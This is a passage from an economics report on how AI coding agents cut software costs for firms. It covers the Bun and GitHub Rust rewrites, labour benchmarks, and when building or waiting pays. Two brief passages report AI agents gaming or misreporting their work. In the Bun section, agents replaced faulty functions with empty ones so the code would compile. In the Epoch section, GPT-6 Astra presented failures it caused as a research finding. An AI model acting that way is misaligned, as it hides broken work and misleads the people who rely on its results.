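The best evidence for this comes from Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. According to Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, and they converted 535,496 lines in 11 days. The tokens cost about $165,000 at list prices, the same as the engineering budget for the bare-bones system in the MIT study. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

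At $200,000 per engineer, that year would have cost $600,000. The AI version cost about $171,000, including 11 days of Sumner's time, which is roughly 70% less. Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells the model he used, but Bun's code is public and Anthropic's coding tool has run on the new version since June.

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service for storing and sharing code, spent about three and a half months rebuilding the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, puts the cost at around $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of one engineer's time. That engineer, Toub (2026), writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. The true cost was somewhat higher because teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect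 the software to other programs, as Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*.

For small employers, cheaper small jobs may matter more than cheaper large ones. Engineer's Codex raises the possibility that a week of an engineer's time could fix 10–20 minor problems instead of one. At $200,000 a year, a week costs about $3,850, so each fix would cost between $190 and $385. Many jobs that were too expensive to justify would become worthwhile.

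### Programs with a known right answer

Sumner and Toub both had an existing program to copy, which settled most questions about what the new one should do. Bun also had more than 60,000 tests that worked whatever language the program was written in, and they contained over a million checks.

The tests were necessary because the agents sometimes took shortcuts. When Sumner asked them to get the program to compile (turn into a form the computer can run), some replaced the faulty functions with empty ones. He noticed and changed the instructions. A firm with no tests might not notice that its new invoice reader skips credit notes.

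Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI, quotes a similar account from Ladybird, a web browser project. Its developer used agents to translate about 25,000 lines of code in two weeks, a job that would have taken months by hand. He required the old and new versions to produce identical output and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts.

An office that has always done a task by hand has no old program to copy, but it does have records. A firm could run an AI-written invoice reader on last year's invoices and compare the results with what the clerks entered. But those entries include the clerks' mistakes, and they don't show why someone held back a payment after a phone call. Engineer's Codex warns that agents miss the hidden behaviour of old software, and they could miss an office's many unrecorded practices too.

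AI-written code isn't limited to translation, however. OpenAI describes an internal product that three engineers started with no existing code. Five months later, their agents had written about a million lines. At the rate the MIT studies use for a client's own engineers, the engineers' time would have cost about $250,000, not counting tokens. OpenAI's engineers could judge the software's quality, which a bakery owner or an accounts manager often can't.

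van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, calls it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines in months. The Bun project shows that one engineer can do something close to this with a smaller, very well-tested program. Van Deursen is more worried about governments and banks, where a few managers may know the rules but nobody has turned them into a million checks.

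Good evidence from small firms outside the software industry is scarce. The company whose three employees built a website in three days, instead of paying an agency $60,000, is a promising example. But errors are easier to see in a website than in a payroll program, and the story comes from executives with a stake in AI.

### Tests on paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that professionals were paid to do. Human judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

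As with OpenAI's professional tasks, AI that succeeds less than half the time can still save money if review is cheap enough. On a $500 project, a buyer could spend at most $12.50 on computing and review without losing money when the success rate was 2.5%. At 41.3%, the limit is about $206, enough for several hours of review at the average US labour cost.

The strongest models are expensive, though. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a set of demanding tests. At the US average, $26.54 would buy about 34 minutes of labour, or it would pay the clerk in the earlier invented example to enter about eight invoices. Those tests are much harder than reading an invoice, and an office can use a cheaper model for easy work. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects Fable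 5.2 to be no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, describes one of its researchers' attempts in February to hand three work tasks to AI models. One routine task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter platform and a website, which takes a person about two hours of tedious steps. OpenAI's browser agent copied the main text to the newsletter but made up the footnotes. The researcher gave agents a 10% chance of being able to do the whole task by the end of the year.

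By October the group had a larger test, with six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch would use to judge an employee's work. They count this as failure, since a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

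A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees. The six included the two models that scored highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

As models improve, the labour saved may rise slowly at first and then jump. When a model scores 65%, somebody has to read all of its work to find the errors. Once it gets a task right nearly every time, the firm can stop checking most of that work. This has already happened with basic charts, which Fable 5.1 usually gets right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates them and has dropped that task from the test. If it keeps dropping tasks that models do reliably, the average score will understate their progress.

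These results suggest that a model can write a large program and still make mistakes in a two-hour office task that nobody has written tests for. Epoch's work involves more judgement than most office routines, so the results don't mean that AI will fail to sort invoices.

### Keeping AI-written software working

The Bun translation introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has fixed. One occurred because a line of code that looked almost the same in both languages worked in the developers' test version of the Rust code but did nothing in the version released to users.

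Since the translation, the team has also completed 11 rounds of AI security review. A testing program runs continuously and sends any faults it finds to Claude, which proposes a fix for a person to review. At the time of Sumner's account, this had led to about 15 changes.

AI can therefore do much of the upkeep as well as the building. Bun's team still has engineers who understand the program, partly because Sumner told the agents to keep its old structure. Jovanović says no human at GitHub read all 800,000 lines, but the company has engineers who can investigate when something breaks.

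A firm without engineers can ask an agent to repair its software, but somebody still has to notice the fault, decide whether the repair is right, and retest the system when the supplier withdraws the model it uses.

No good figures exist for how much AI reduces the upkeep of a small firm's software over several years, because few such systems are old enough. In *Has AI reopened the custom vs off-the-shelf software debate?*, Khamooshi (2026) considers a 20–40% reduction in the time needed to fix faults, but only as an illustration. If the whole upkeep bill for the bare-bones system fell by 40%, it would still be about $73,700 a year.

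### The bakery with cheaper software

The bakery with five bakers would need a much larger reduction than that, because upkeep above $14,400 a year would cancel its whole saving even if the system were free to build. The table applies different price cuts to the bare-bones system, whose price already excludes the cost of data and computing.

| Price cut | Cost over five years, present value | Result for the bakery |
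|---|---|---|
| Free build, same upkeep | $558,000 | Loses $493,000 |
| Build and upkeep both 70% cheaper | $217,000 | Loses $152,000 |
| Build and upkeep both 90% cheaper | $72,000 | Loses $7,000 |
| Build and upkeep both 95% cheaper | $36,000 | Gains $29,000 |

To break even, the bakery would need both costs to fall by about 91%, or about 87% if the saving includes benefits and taxes. The 70% reduction for Bun wouldn't be enough, even if it applied to upkeep too. But a reduction of over 90% no longer seems far-fetched for a simple system, since one engineer with agents can now do work that used to take a team.

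Instead of using a custom system, the bakery could have a baker photograph the ingredients with a phone and ask a general model whether they look spoiled. At $20 a month, a subscription would cost only $240 a year. But however good the model is, the bakery saves nothing unless taking the photograph is faster than looking at the ingredients, and for a tray of eggs it probably isn't.

Office work is a better fit because the material is often already on a computer. Suppose a clerk spends five hours a week assembling a sales report from several spreadsheets, which costs about $12,200 a year at $47 an hour. With a coding agent, the clerk builds a tool in two days for about $850, including $100 of tokens. Checking the reports takes an hour a week and fixing the tool takes two hours a month, which together cost about $3,600 a year. The tool therefore frees time worth about $8,600 a year and pays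 for itself in five weeks, if the firm makes good use of that time.

These figures are invented but reasonable. Under the MIT method, a task this small would never have qualified as worth automating. For work like this, the case for AI-written code is convincing.

However, the firm still employs the clerk, who now has about three and a half more hours a week for other work, so one such tool won't reduce the payroll unless the clerk's paid hours fall. Ten such tools in the same office would free about 1,840 hours a year, close to a full-time job. If AI-written code reduces salary bills in small firms, it will probably do so through many small tools.

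### The costs that fall and the costs that remain

The price of programming has fallen much faster than the price of everything around it.

| Cost | Effect of general models and AI-written code |
|---|---|
| Training data | Mostly disappears where written instructions are enough |
| Programming | Falls a lot, especially where tests define the right answer |
| Computing | Moves from training to a charge for each case |
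| Testing and review | Takes up more of the budget, because people check code they didn't write |
| Upkeep | Repairs get cheaper, but changes to the supplier's model add work |
| Finding out the rules and exceptions | Changes little |
| Security and legal responsibility | Stay with the firm |
| Turning saved hours into lower pay | Stays just as hard |

Small firms benefit most from no longer having to collect training data. The 29,000 labelled images priced earlier cost about $70,000, whether a firm has 200 cases a month or 20,000. At two cents a case, a general model costs the firm with 200 cases a month $48 a year. A firm would need 3.5 million cases before the charges reached $70,000. Very large users may still want to train their own model, so scale can affect which kind of AI a firm should use even when it no longer determines whether to automate. Agents that take many steps per case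 would raise these charges, as firms saw in their 2026 token bills.

Finding out the rules is the hardest work to avoid. An agent can interview clerks and read old emails, which should help. But when two managers disagree about which invoices need approval, the agent can't decide for them. The biologist in Patel's example would still have to teach a model what one laboratory's slides look like.

Khamooshi expects firms to spend less on code and more on managing the product, improving data and controlling what the AI is allowed to do. He thinks firms should keep payroll and basic accounting in packaged software, because the supplier keeps it secure and up to date, and they could build their own tools on top. Khamooshi runs a school that teaches companies about AI, so he stands to gain if they need more management, but his advice on payroll fits what happened with Phoenix. Cheaper code would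 have helped Canada's government write the missing functions, but the system would still have had to handle just as many pay rules.

### When waiting pays

If building costs are falling quickly, a firm can lose money by building a profitable system too early. Suppose a system would save S dollars a year indefinitely, after upkeep and running costs. It costs C dollars to build today, that cost falls at a rate of g a year, and the firm earns interest at a rate of r a year on unspent money.

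By waiting a year, the firm gives up S. In return, it earns about r × C in interest and pays about g × C less for the system. It should therefore build once:

S ≥ (r + g) × C

If C is $100,000, r is 5% and the price isn't falling, the system is worth building if it saves at least $5,000 a year. If the price is falling by 30% a year, the threshold rises to $35,000 a year. A system that saves $14,000 a year is then profitable to build today, but the firm would do better to wait.

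The value today of building after T years, with prices and interest changing continuously, is:

Value = e^(−rT) × (S / r − C × e^(−gT))

For a saving of $14,000 a year, building now is worth $180,000. The value is highest, at about $206,000, if the firm waits about three years until the price has fallen to $40,000, so waiting gains it about $26,000. The wait is limited because the threshold falls along with the price.

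The rule assumes that the whole price falls, but some of it may not. Suppose $60,000 of the $100,000 is for meetings, legal review and staff training, which don't get cheaper, and only the other $40,000 falls. Waiting a year then earns $5,000 in interest and saves $12,000 through lower prices, so the threshold is $17,000 instead of $35,000. Fast progress in AI is therefore a good reason to delay a project that is mostly programming, but a much weaker reason to delay one that is mostly reorganising an office.

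S is what remains after upkeep. The bakery's upkeep of $122,840 a year makes its S negative, so it should wait however cheap the build becomes.

### Custom systems that go out of date

A better general product can make a custom system obsolete long before it stops working. This happened to the classifier for Spanish electricity bills, because later general models read unfamiliar layouts far better than it did.

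Suppose a firm pays $100,000 for a system that saves $35,000 a year. Over five years, it expects to gain about $59,000 in present value. If a product with the same net saving comes out after two years, the system's only advantage is the $68,000 it saved before then, and the firm would have been about $32,000 better off if it had waited.

Nobody knows when such a product will appear, but a firm can include the risk in the waiting rule. If the chance is h each year, waiting also gives the firm that chance of never having to pay for the build:

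S ≥ (r + g + h) × C

With a 20% chance each year, the threshold for the $100,000 system rises from $35,000 to $55,000. The risk is highest for work that many firms share, such as reading invoices, because suppliers have the most to gain from selling a product for it. A procedure that only one firm uses is less likely to attract a supplier, so a custom system for it may last longer.

Once a firm has built the system, it can't recover the $100,000, so it should compare only the system's upkeep and running costs with the price of the new product plus the cost of switching. A system that costs $10,000 a year to maintain and run can be worth keeping even if it would not be worth building today.

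The firm paid for a written list of exceptions, clean supplier records and a set of invoices with the right answers, all of which will help with any later system, whether custom or bought. A firm that expects to automate in a few years can start on these now, since they aren't getting much cheaper. Good test cases will also give its agents some of the help that Sumner's agents had.

### Reasons to build now

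Waiting loses money if the saving is large enough. If a $100,000 system would save $60,000 a year, delaying it by a year gives up $60,000 to gain $35,000. At the same rates, the clerk's $850 reporting tool needs to save only about $300 a year to justify building it now, far less than the $8,600 it is worth. Cheap code is therefore a reason to build many small tools now but postpone some large systems.

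Building a system also shows a firm's staff which cases are difficult, how often the AI is wrong and who has to approve a change. Such experience may explain why mainframe sites with a lot of their own software started late but caught up with the others. Some of what staff learn will go out of date as models change, but their knowledge of the firm's own work should last. They can learn much of this from a small trial, without the cost of a full system.

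A firm that waits to automate may lose customers as well as the saving if a rival automates first and lowers its prices. But when every firm can buy the same general model, competition tends to make them pass the saving on to customers, so an early start may bring only a year or two of extra profit. The pressure to automate early is strongest where labour makes up most of the price. A call centre could lose a contract to a cheaper automated rival, but a bakery is unlikely to lose customers to another bakery that processes its invoices for less.
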